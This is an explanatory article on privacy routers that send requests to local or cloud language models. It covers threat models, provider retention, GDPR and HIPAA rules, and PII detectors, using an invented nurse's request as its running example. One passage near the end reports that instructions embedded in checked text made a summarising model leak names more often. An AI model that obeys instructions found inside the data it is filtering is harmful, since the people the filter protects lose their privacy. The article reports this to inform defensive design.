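# Privacy-based routing between local and cloud language models, and how it fails

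## What a privacy router does and whom it guards against

A privacy router is software that uses a privacy policy to decide what happens to a request before a language model answers it. It can pass the request to a local model, which runs on hardware that the user or their organisation controls. It can also send some or all of the text to a cloud model, a stronger model that an outside provider runs, often after removing personal data. NVIDIA uses the term for one part of OpenShell, its software for running agents, which are language models that act over several steps by calling tools such as search or email. This router keeps sensitive material on the device, where open models handle it, and calls models such as Claude and GPT only when the owner's policy allows it.

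People run two models because the cloud model usually gives the better answer, but its operator receives the text. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes the pair as a trusted but weaker model and an untrusted but powerful one. Li and colleagues worry that providers will train on what users type, and that someone will break into the providers' servers. Using only the local model avoids both problems but gives up the cloud models' skill at planning long tasks, as *PlanTwin* (2026) points out. Deleting the private parts and sending the rest can also make the cloud model less useful. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a job application email written from a CV. If the names are removed from the CV, the cloud model cannot use what it knows about them.

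### An invented request

Maria Keller does not exist, and neither does her request:

> I'm Maria Keller, 43, the school nurse in a town of 6,000 people. Please write a letter to my head teacher asking for eight weeks' leave for chemotherapy. My staff number is 20417 and my phone number is 555-0142.

Nearly everything in it is personally identifiable information (PII), which is data that identifies a person, either alone or in combination. Her name, staff number and phone number are direct identifiers because each identifies one person by itself. Her age, her occupation and the size of her town are quasi-identifiers. Many people share each one, but together they can single someone out. She would least like a stranger to connect the chemotherapy with her.

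k-anonymity is a measure of how far the details narrow the field. The number k counts the people who fit whatever a text still contains, and k = 1 means that only one person fits. Take the three direct identifiers out of Maria's request, and anyone who learns which town she lives in may still arrive at k = 1, since a town of that size has few school nurses and perhaps only one who is 43.

### From the keyboard to the provider's logs

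Keeping Maria's text on her own device reduces the number of possible readers, but she may still not be the only one. On a work laptop, the school's IT staff or other software may have access. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) considers an ordinary program with no special privileges, such as a browser extension or an editor plugin, that runs under the same user account as the local model. Such a program could read prompts that remain in memory or in application files after the model has answered. The paper also considers one client of a shared local model recovering another client's conversation.

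Encryption hides a prompt's wording from anyone listening on the network, as *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) assumes. A listener can still see when packets travel and how large they are. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy for language models in healthcare, warns that these patterns can reveal how much health information a prompt contains. Ordinary encryption also protects text only while it travels between servers, and a server that needs to process the text decrypts it.

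A message usually goes next to the application server, which belongs to the company that made the chat app. The company's staff can read what arrives there unless it restricts their access, and so can anyone who gets into its database. Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper", an app that passes its users' messages on to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, it left hundreds of millions of private messages exposed, some of them about suicide. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) puts the number of affected users above 25 million and traces the leak to an exposed database, so it did not require a failure by the model providers.

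Many applications then send the request through a gateway, a server that relays their requests to several models. Gateways keep logs so that developers can track costs and find faults, and what those logs hold depends on a setting that Maria will never see. Cloudflare's *Logging* describes logs that are on by default and can include the full prompt and response. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) explains that a developer can now mark a request so that the log keeps details such as the model's name and the cost but leaves out the text. LiteLLM, a rival gateway, logs message text only when an administrator has turned that option on, according to its *UI Spend Log Settings*.

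Resellers that offer many models through one account are in much the same position. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* that one of them, 302.ai, left a database open on the internet, and that the files included chat records.

The provider runs the cloud model and ordinarily has the text in readable form, unless it uses an attested cloud, whose hardware proves cryptographically which software it is running before a device sends data. The provider can also be several companies. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how a break-in at a company that hosts models exposed conversations that people had typed into Notion, a note-taking application. When customers choose OpenAI's US or EU addresses, even requests sent directly to OpenAI pass through a Cloudflare service that decrypts the traffic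 within the chosen region.

Finally, the provider keeps logs. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it sees a need to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a similar 30-day period for its API, with similar exceptions.

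Business customers can ask for zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, except for images that its systems flag as possible child abuse material. Anthropic has withdrawn the option for its strongest models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since June 2026 it has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic staff cannot read the retained text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can read it in cases such as an automated flag for potential harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. A router tends to send hard requests to the strongest cloud model, so this exception applies to the requests it is most likely to send out.

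Companies along the chain may not honour such settings. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, planted canary tokens in two million prompts. A canary token is a unique string, such as a web address or a password, that alerts its owner when somebody uses it. The tokens revealed three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and zero-retention settings that had no effect. Maria cannot check from her side whether such a setting works.

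### Where the filter sits

A filter therefore protects only against the stops that come after it. Hoeijmakers (2026) reached this conclusion in *Where should the AI actually run?* from a common design in which the browser sends the message to the application server, where a filter removes the personal information before the rest goes to the model. The provider never receives Maria's phone number, but the application's owner already has it. If the same filter runs in the browser instead, the application server may never receive the number either. Similarly, a filter at the gateway doesn't hide personal information from the application server upstream, and it may not keep that information out of the gateway's own logs if the log entry is written from the original request.

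*Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a filter that the US government's National Design Studio built on this principle. It runs in the browser, after the user types text and before the text is sent. Groot and Coristine consider it nearly impossible for an outsider to verify what a remote service does with text, partly because a new version of the provider's software may start logging by accident. That seems right for ordinary cloud services, and it is the main reason for putting the router on the device, although whatever runs there has to be small.

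### Four observers

Most research in this area assumes that the provider is honest but curious. *Whistledown* (2025) defines this as a provider that runs the service correctly but may keep and analyse every prompt it receives. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) justifies the assumption of honesty by arguing that customers would leave a provider they caught tampering.

In *PromptGraph* (2026), such a provider sees the altered prompt, its own model's response and the publicly known method of alteration, but not the original text or the table that links each placeholder to the detail it replaced. It might try to reconstruct a hidden value, or only to infer what kind of value was hidden. It may also have information from other sources. Agyemang and colleagues note that removing a company's name from a prompt does not hide the company's identity from a provider that bills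 it.

A breach can happen at any system that handles a request, and whoever obtains the data is bound by no contract but gets only what that system had kept. Storing data only briefly therefore helps a good deal against theft, though it does very little against a provider that reads requests as they arrive.

An insider who reads logs may work for the provider, the gateway, the application or the user's own employer. Maria might mind an insider at her employer most, since a colleague who looks after the school's gateway would recognise her at once. Logs can also hold more than their designers intended. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes custom protective filters that returned the whole request record. The gateway then logged the filters' output, including passwords and access keys in plain text, which administrators with access to the spending logs could read. Agyemang and colleagues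 group subpoenas with insiders because both lead to the stored prompts.

The outsider with web search needs no access to the path. This person finds a redacted text, perhaps because somebody leaked, published or forwarded it, and compares what remains with public pages such as a school's staff list. The aim is re-identification, which means working out who a text is about after the identifiers have been removed. *PromptGraph* explicitly excludes attacks that draw on records about the particular user, and this outsider relies entirely on such records. A defence can therefore do well against an honest but curious provider, as that paper defines one, and still fail against this outsider.

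### What the router can do with a request

The router can take four actions. One is to keep Maria's request local, so the local model writes the letter and no provider sees anything.

The router can redact text before sending it to the cloud model. Redaction means removing or masking chosen parts of the text, often by replacing each detail with a visible tag called a placeholder. The cloud model then receives text about PERSON_1, aged 43, a school nurse with staff number ID_1, and writes a letter containing those tags.

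The router can have the local model rewrite the request as a less revealing prompt and send that to the cloud model. For example, the prompt might ask for a formal letter from an employee who needs eight weeks of medical leave, without mentioning that the employee is a nurse or that the treatment is chemotherapy. If the local model then combines the reply with the original request to produce the finished letter, Li and colleagues call the process privacy-conscious delegation.

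The router can also send the request as written. That would be a poor choice here, but it would be fine if Maria had only asked how long this kind of letter should be.

A router needs several parts to choose among these options and carry out the choice. They usually work in order, starting with a policy that states what may leave the device and for what purpose. The policy can be based on the type of data or on contextual integrity, which considers the norms of the setting in which the information moves.

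Next, a detector looks for the details that the policy covers. Its precision is the share of flagged items that it was right to flag, and its recall is the share of items needing a flag that got one. Suppose the policy covers direct identifiers, and the detector flags Maria's name and phone number but misses her staff number. Its precision is 100% and its recall is two-thirds. Recall matters more for privacy. Agyemang and colleagues note that a redactor that catches 95% of email addresses leaks the other 5%. When precision is low, the redactor also removes details that the cloud model needs.

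Designs differ in how they then choose the route. In *PRISM* (2025), the device first estimates how sensitive the names and other details in a request are, then chooses between the cloud, the device and a collaboration of the two. Agyemang and colleagues route by difficulty instead. A small local model first sorts requests into trivial and complex, answers the trivial ones, and passes only the complex ones to the detector. A request that is both complex and very private therefore still goes to the cloud, with only redaction and rewriting to protect it.

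The rewriter alters text before it goes to the cloud by redacting it, rephrasing it or adding noise. Differential privacy formalizes the use of noise by adding calibrated randomness, so that an output reveals only a bounded amount about any one input. The bound is set by a parameter, ε. Changing one input can multiply or divide the probability of any given output by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more noise and less leakage. *PlanTwin* cautions that the technique is hard to apply directly to free text. For example, the noise option that Agyemang and colleagues built swaps each eligible word for a similar one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is about 1.8% at their default of ε = 4, so "chemotherapy" would almost always be sent unchanged.

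In the last step, reassembly, software on the device replaces the placeholders in the returned letter with Maria's real name and numbers, or the local model works them into the text. This requires a table of what each placeholder replaced, which lists everything the router was trying to hide. Agyemang and colleagues keep the table in memory for a single request and then discard it. They accept that nobody can restore the letter if the program crashes mid-request, because they consider a copy on disk a worse leak than the one they set out to prevent.

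### Points of failure

- The policy allows a flow of information that it ought to forbid.
- The detector misses a private detail, or flags one that the task needs.
- The router sends out a request that should have stayed local, or keeps one that the local model cannot handle.
- The rewriter leaves a revealing phrase in place or changes what the user asked for.
- The remaining details still fit only one person.
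- Reassembly puts the wrong value back, or none.
- An agent's tool sends out or brings in private data that no filter checks.
- Conversation history or memory carries a removed detail into a later request.
- The choice of route, or the record of it, gives away what the text concealed.
- The installed product does not do what its maker describes.

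## Deciding which information may leave the device

A router enforces its owner's policy, so even with a perfect detector, information about Maria's chemotherapy will leave the device if the policy allows it. The owner can base the policy on the type of data, its source, or whether the task needs it.

### By type, by source or by need

A policy by type lists categories, such as names, phone numbers and account numbers, and the router removes whatever falls into them. The list is easy to audit because anyone can check whether it includes staff numbers. In Maria's request, it would cover her name, her phone number and, if the list includes the school's format, her staff number. It would not catch the combination of her age, job and town. Adding "occupation" to the list would fix that but damage many ordinary requests. The list also needs regular updates, because every country has its own identity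 numbers and every employer its own staff numbers.

A type list also removes details that the task needs. A question about when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, for example, has to include her name. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) call this error over-removal, and they call sending sensitive details that the task doesn't need over-disclosure. They argue that type lists cause both errors because a list doesn't account for what the user is asking.

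A policy by source routes text according to where it came from. The owner marks a folder, a mailbox or a database, and nothing from it leaves the device. This protects even details that no detector would recognise, such as a remark about somebody's marriage, because the router doesn't have to understand the text. But the rule is crude, and a blank form in Maria's health folder stays local along with her scan results. If she types "chemotherapy" into a request, the folder rule doesn't apply, because the word came from the keyboard. It also doesn't apply to a paragraph copied out of the folder, unless the software labels the text and carries the label through every copy and summary. Someone also has to keep marking new folders as they appear.

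A need-based policy lets a detail leave the device only if the cloud model needs it for the task, so it holds back sensitive details that people mention in passing. Estimates of how common such details are differ widely. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found sensitive details irrelevant to the task in 2,849 of 11,305 filtered conversations (about a quarter) from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations. In their own search of some 50,000 queries from WildChat, a similar collection, they picked out only 656, or a little over 1%. The two searches filtered their material differently, so neither figure is a good guide to what one user's requests contain.

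A need policy has no list to maintain, but a model must judge each request, and an auditor can't look up in advance what the model will decide. The policy also doesn't protect sensitive details that the request depends on. Someone who asks whether two cancer drugs interact has to name the drugs, so the policy sends their names.

It therefore makes sense to use all three. Source rules can come first, since they block information without exception and are easy to check. A type list can then cover direct identifiers, which the cloud model seldom needs because the device can put them back afterwards. The need test then applies only to quasi-identifiers and sensitive facts, where lists work badly.

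### Contextual integrity

The need test is a simplified form of contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. She argues that whether it is proper to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting in which people share it. For example, a clinic may properly send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

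The theory describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, for example in confidence or with the subject's consent. Changing any of the five can make a proper flow improper.

Huang and colleagues put this in terms a router can use. The sender is the user, the recipient is the cloud model, and the transmission principle is that the model gets only what it needs to help. In their example, a user mentions a peanut allergy. If the user wants snacks for a hike, the cloud model needs to know about the allergy because it may otherwise suggest peanuts. If the user wants a Python script that renames files, the allergy is irrelevant and the router should remove it. The sender, recipient, subject and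 type of information are the same in both cases, so a policy based on information type has to treat them alike and will get one wrong.

This version is narrower than Nissenbaum's theory, because need is only one possible transmission principle. Suppose Maria asks how to support a pupil who has told her in confidence about an eating disorder. Useful advice depends on mentioning the disorder, so the need test allows it to be sent to the cloud model. But the subject of the information is now the pupil, who confided in a school nurse, not a software company. A policy based on need should therefore have a stricter rule for information about other people.

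Maria has chosen to tell her head teacher about the chemotherapy, and that flow of information is hers to decide on. Telling the cloud provider is a separate flow, and the model can draft a good letter about "medical treatment" without the word "chemotherapy". The router should therefore decide what to send based on what the cloud model needs, which is often less than the finished letter needs.

### What European law counts as personal data

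The law limits where the owner can draw these lines. If Maria's school is in the EU and runs the router, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the personal data it processes, with extra protection for health data. The GDPR doesn't use the term PII, as *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out, so "PII removed" is not a legal status. The regulation covers pseudonymous data but not anonymous data.

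ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* (2025) explains that, under Article 4(5) of the GDPR, data is pseudonymised if nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. A router that replaces Maria's name with PERSON_1 and keeps the table linking the two on the device is designed to meet this definition. It may still fall short if it leaves her age, job and town in the text, since a colleague could identify her from those details without the table.

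Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, pseudonymous data is information about an identifiable person if someone could use additional information to link it back to that person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the organisation or another person is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. That wording left open whether redacted text is personal data for a recipient who has no access to the table matching placeholders to the original details.

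The Court of Justice of the EU considered this question in *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually known as EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte after replacing each person's identity with a code. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

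The EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data in every case and for everyone. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that its status depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation's definitions are identical to the GDPR's, so the ruling also applies under the GDPR.

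The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. The Court judged that duty from the position of the organisation collecting the data, at the time of collection, when the comments were plainly personal data. By the same reasoning, Maria's school would have to tell its staff that a cloud provider receives their requests, even if redaction makes the text anonymous to the provider.

Redaction may not achieve even that much if the provider works on the school's instructions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026, require a company that processes data on another organisation's behalf to judge whether the data is personal from that organisation's perspective. For example, if a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, the records are personal data for the agency because the retailer can identify the customers. By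 contrast, an independent research institute that receives patient records from a hospital judges whether it can identify the patients by its own means.

A provider that answers prompts only as the school directs looks much more like the agency. The school holds the placeholder table, so the redacted prompt would remain personal data for both the school and the provider. If a provider used the prompts for its own purposes, such as training, and couldn't identify Maria, the redacted prompt might not be personal data for that provider, though this wouldn't make the provider a better choice for her.

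The EDPB doesn't require zero risk. The chance of identification has to be insignificant in practice. Its draft offers three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attributes relating to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect the data with other records about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

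Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. These criteria suit tables of records better than prompts. A prompt about one person is almost certain to fail the first criterion, so a router must rely almost entirely on the further analysis, which examines whether the remaining details would single somebody out. Some authorities set a numerical threshold for this. Krčo and colleagues report that the UK standard for health data requires at least five people to fit the details (k = 5). "A 43-year-old school nurse in a town of 6,000" would almost certainly fail that test.

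Under the EDPB's draft, a provider's contractual promise not to identify anyone doesn't count as a legal prohibition. It can only supplement technical measures, because the parties may revise or ignore it. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would bother to identify the person. The people whose abilities may count include rogue employees, criminals, and the person's own colleagues, so the draft is stricter than the usual research assumption of a single honest but curious provider.

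The EDPB's guidance on pseudonymisation is less settled. A draft from January 2025 treated pseudonymised text as personal data even when one party held the text and another held the key, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's later ruling. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* describes a consultation at which 115 participants discussed the ruling's effects. The final guidelines are still on the EDPB's work programme for 2026–2027. The anonymisation guidelines aren't final either. Their consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

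### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the new wording, whether data counted as personal would have depended on the organisation holding it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the change, arguing that the test should be whether that particular organisation can realistically identify someone.

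The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the revised GDPR definition of personal data. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted the definition to state what personal data is rather than what it isn't. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, since that would change the scope of the law.

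The member states sided with them. Their common position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that new wording would clarify what pseudonymisation is and when someone is identifiable. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament settles its own position, and in mid-November Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still called the GDPR changes "planned". A policy written now should therefore use the current definition as the Court interprets it.

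### The American health rules

De-identification has a legal purpose more than a technical one, because the law regulates data that identifies a person (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining de-identification*). HIPAA, the US health privacy law, offers two ways to exempt data from regulation, which differ much as a list of information types differs from a judgement about context.

The Safe Harbor route requires an organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, record and account numbers, most geographic areas smaller than a state, and all parts of a date except the year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a person from what remains. Ages below 90 can stay, and occupation isn't on the list of identifiers.

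A US clinic that applied the list mechanically to Maria's details would remove her name, staff number and phone number, and the town's name if she had given it. It would keep her age of 43, her job as a school nurse and the fact that she is having chemotherapy, and quite possibly the size of her town. If the clinic realises how few people fit that description, the actual-knowledge condition rules the text out, but software that only matches categories cannot detect this.

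Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of identification by an anticipated recipient is very small, and document the methods and results. The expert can consider combinations of details and what the recipient already knows. This takes time and money, so a hospital can't consult an expert about every prompt. It would presumably have the expert assess the router's whole procedure, and reassess it when the detector or the policy changed.

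HIPAA binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. It wouldn't normally apply when Maria writes to her head teacher about her own treatment. When a product advertises "HIPAA-grade" redaction to ordinary users, the label describes the categories of information it redacts and doesn't give those users HIPAA's legal protection.

### When the router cannot decide

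A policy also needs a default for when a check is uncertain or unavailable. A router that fails closed holds the request back, while one that fails open sends it on as though the check had passed.

When the detector is unsure whether a phrase is private, the router needs a probability threshold for removing it. Let p be the probability that the phrase is private, L the harm from leaking it and R the harm from removing it needlessly. The expected harm is pL if the phrase is sent and (1 − p)R if it is removed, so removal is better when p is greater than R/(L + R). If a leak is nine times as bad as a needless removal, the router should remove anything with more than a 10% chance of being private. A 50% threshold is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

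A detector that crashes is more dangerous than one that returns an uncertain result, because a crash can look the same as finding no private details. If the router receives an empty list after a timeout, it may send Maria's request to the cloud as written. The program needs to treat "no findings" and "no answer" as different outcomes, and to block the request when there is no answer.

The local model may also be down, perhaps because the laptop has run out of memory. Developers often give a gateway a fallback model for when the first choice fails. This makes the system more reliable, but if the fallback for a local model is a cloud model, the system fails open and sends private requests off the device whenever the local model is down. Falling back from cloud to local only lowers the quality of the answers.

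If the router fails closed and refuses to help, Maria may paste the whole request into an ordinary chatbot on her phone, with no filter. The router should therefore offer her an alternative when it blocks a request, such as a standard letter to fill in. Failing open can be the right choice if delay would do more harm than disclosure, as when a nurse needs urgent advice about an overdose. The owner should make that exception in advance and for named situations, because a timeout can happen whether or not a request is urgent.

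### Asking the user

Many designers prefer to let the user decide doubtful cases, which works only if the user reads the question. People who see many such questions often don't. Felt and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's encryption certificate, compared with 33% for Firefox users. The gap suggests that prompt design matters a great deal, although the browsers also have different users.

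Neither study covered permission prompts for sending text to a cloud model, which people may read more carefully at first. But a router that asked about every doubtful phrase would soon show many prompts a day, and users would have good reason to stop reading them. The European Commission gives "consent fatigue" as a reason for reducing cookie notices.

A router should therefore ask rarely and show the exact text it proposes to send. For example, it should ask Maria "Send 'chemotherapy' to the cloud model?" rather than "Allow cloud processing?", which doesn't show her what she would be approving. If she doesn't reply, the router should treat that as a refusal. It should apply a remembered "yes" only to the same kind of detail in the same kind of task, so that a single hasty approval doesn't cover all later requests.

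A user's consent is not always enough, even when the user reads carefully. Maria can't consent on behalf of the pupil who confided in her. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer, so if the school runs the router, it will usually need a legal basis other than consent.

### A policy for Maria's request

Applied to Maria's letter, the combined policy might look like this:

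| Detail | Rule | What the cloud model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller | Type: direct identifier | A placeholder, which the device later replaces |
| Staff number and phone number | Type: direct identifier | Nothing; the device adds them to the finished letter |
| Age 43 | Need: the letter doesn't require it | Nothing |
| School nurse | Need: a general term will do | "An employee" |
| Town of 6,000 people | Need: the letter doesn't require it | Nothing |
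| Eight weeks' leave | Need: the letter depends on it | "Eight weeks" |
| Chemotherapy | Need: a general term will do | "Medical treatment" |
| Any file from her health folder | Source: marked as local | Nothing |

If the detector returns no result, the local model writes the whole letter. If the local model is also down, Maria gets a standard letter to complete by hand. The router doesn't need to ask for her consent here, because the cloud model can do its part without any details she might want to protect.

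## Detecting personal data in a request

The policy for Maria's letter has one rule for her phone number and another for her illness, so the router first has to find both in the text. A detector marks stretches of text, called spans, and gives each a type such as "name" or "phone number". Some detectors use only the pattern of characters in a span, while others also use the surrounding words.

### Pattern rules and named-entity recognition

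The simplest detectors search for text patterns, which a developer writes as regular expressions. An expression for three digits, a hyphen and four more digits finds Maria's phone number, 555-0142, but also any part number in the same format. Further checks remove some of these false matches. According to PDF Tools, which sells redaction software, detectors usually run each expression, optionally check a match's format and checksum, then raise the match's score if related words appear nearby. A checksum is a calculation that the digits of a genuine number must satisfy. The Luhn check, used for payment cards, rejects nine out of ten random numbers.

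Maria's staff number is harder to detect because "20417" is five digits long, like an American ZIP code. A rule can require the words "staff number" nearby, but whoever writes it must also include variants such as "payroll no." and "employee ID".

Names have no fixed format, so named-entity recognition (NER) finds them with a model trained on text in which people have labelled the names of persons, places and organisations. The model classifies each word partly by the words around it, so it can distinguish a colleague named Jordan from the country.

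Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines both methods. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes a set of "recognizers" that run over the text. Some use regular expressions, and others take names and places from an NER model, by default one from the spaCy software library. A separate component looks for supporting words near each match and can raise the match's score if it finds them. It compares the dictionary forms of words, so "phones" counts as "phone". Presidio returns a type, a start and end position and a score for each finding, and the owner sets the minimum score that counts.

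### Labelling every token: OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that can run on a laptop or in a browser. It is a token classifier, a model that labels every token (a word or piece of a word) in one pass. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each token, because each layer sends the token to 4 of its 128 small subnetworks.

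OpenAI (2026) converted a text-generating model into one that detects personal data. A text-generating model processes text from left to right, which makes it harder to recognize personal data when the identifying words come afterward, as in "555-0142 is my phone number". OpenAI changed the model so that each token can use information from 128 tokens on either side. It also replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that predicts a label, then trained the modified model on public and synthetic text.

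Privacy Filter covers eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for a token that begins a span, lies inside it, ends it or forms a span by itself. For example, "Maria Keller" should get "begin person" and "end person". One more label marks background text, for a total of 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels.

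Choosing the best label for each token separately can produce a span that begins and never ends. Privacy Filter therefore scores whole sequences of labels. Leaving out the terms for the start and end of the text, the score of a sequence y is

S(y) = Σ e(t, y_t) + Σ a(y_(t−1), y_t)

where e is the model's score for a label at token t, and a is the score for moving from one label to the next. Impossible moves, such as from "begin" straight to "background", are ruled out. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence without trying them all. It works through the text token by token and keeps, for each of the 33 labels, only the best sequence so far that ends in that label.

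In an example with invented numbers, "Maria" scores 2.0 as the beginning of a name, 1.8 as a single-word name and 0.5 as background. "Keller" scores 1.0 as background and 0.9 as the end of a name, and every permitted move between labels scores zero. Choosing the best label for each token separately gives "begin, background", which is not permitted. Among the permitted sequences, "begin, end" totals 2.9, "single, background" 2.8 and "background, background" 1.5. The decoder picks the first and marks the full name, whereas the second would have left "Keller" unmarked.

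The owner can also adjust the detector by changing the move scores. Adding 1.5 to the score for staying in the background raises "background, background" to 3.0, so the detector leaves the whole name unmarked. Lowering that score makes the detector catch more personal data but raise more false alarms. The balance between missed data and false alarms at a given setting is the detector's operating point. Changing the scores can't add a category such as "illness", which requires further training.

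### A browser-sized alternative

Privacy Filter is small for a language model, but it is a large download for a web page. Groot and Coristine give its size as about 2.8 GB, which would take 38 minutes to download on a slow 10-megabit connection. Their own filter, Rampart, released in June 2026, is 14.7 MB and would take about 12 seconds. Rampart uses regular expressions with validity checks to find structured details such as phone and account numbers, and MiniLM, a small language model, to find names and street addresses. Its median running time in a browser is 3.9 milliseconds.

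Rampart is still an alpha release and supports seven languages, all in the Latin alphabet. In its makers' examples, it removes a name and a street address but leaves the town, ZIP code and monthly income. The makers probably chose to keep these details because someone looking for affordable housing needs to include them, but they can also help identify a person.

Groot and Coristine report that Rampart caught 98.4% of private terms in 30,000 test rows, against 97.4% for Privacy Filter and 65% for Presidio. Much of Rampart's training material came from the same dataset as the test rows, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the three tools compare on other data. The result does show that a very small model can learn that dataset well.

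### Prompted language models

A general-purpose language model can also detect personal data when instructed to list it or replace it with tags. The owner can add categories such as "occupation" or "health condition" by editing a sentence in the instructions. This flexibility suits a policy based on need, but *PII-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) found that models which detected basic PII adequately were poor at judging which details a query needed, especially when it involved several people.

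Prompted models also fail in ways that a classifier can't. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of language model as redactors. Without extra training or worked examples, open models failed to produce the requested masked sentence so often that the researchers didn't calculate precision and recall for them. Some models also added tags for details that weren't in the text, such as a name tag at the end of "Thank you for your interest". Speed is another drawback. GPT-4 took nearly eight seconds to generate 150 tokens, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model took 1.7 seconds.

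Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked a small local model to return its findings in a fixed format. The model produced unreadable output for 14 of 560 messy texts. For a router, each of these is a missing answer and doesn't show that the text is free of personal data.

Instructions in the text being checked can also interfere with the check. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use Claude without revealing who they are. When conversations contained unusual names, 3.9% of the summaries leaked the name. This rose to 18.2% when the user's message also asked the model to keep the name intact, even if it looked like a typo. People make such requests innocently. If Maria wrote "please spell my name exactly as I have", a prompted detector might follow that instruction and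 leave her name in.

### OpenAI's own tests

The most often cited result for Privacy Filter is a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.94 on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset in six languages. It comes from AI4Privacy, which publishes datasets for training and testing detectors. The recall is measured per token, so a detector that marks three-quarters of the tokens in an address gets three-quarters of the credit, even though the unmarked house number may be enough to locate the home.

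OpenAI also built harder tests. One used about 1,200 short English lines in each of three forms: with a clue before the private value ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), with the clue after it, and with no clue at all. Recall fell sharply for some categories and hardly at all for others:

| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |
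| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

The low score without clues is partly excusable, since a person might not recognise a bare string of digits as a phone number either. The address scores are more worrying, because the filter missed more than half of the addresses even when the wording identified them as addresses.

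Recall also varied by language. On lines where the clue came first, it was 0.956 for English but between 0.715 (Turkish) and 0.821 (Korean) for the eleven other languages tested. The English set has the same number of lines as the clue-before set in the table, but overall recall on that set was only 0.863, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The gap between languages is therefore more informative than the exact recall figures.

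Unusual formatting also made personal details harder to detect. Recall was 0.674 when digits were spelled out as words and 0.631 when extra spaces broke up the value. In text using the phonetic alphabet, precision fell to 0.273 because "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names.

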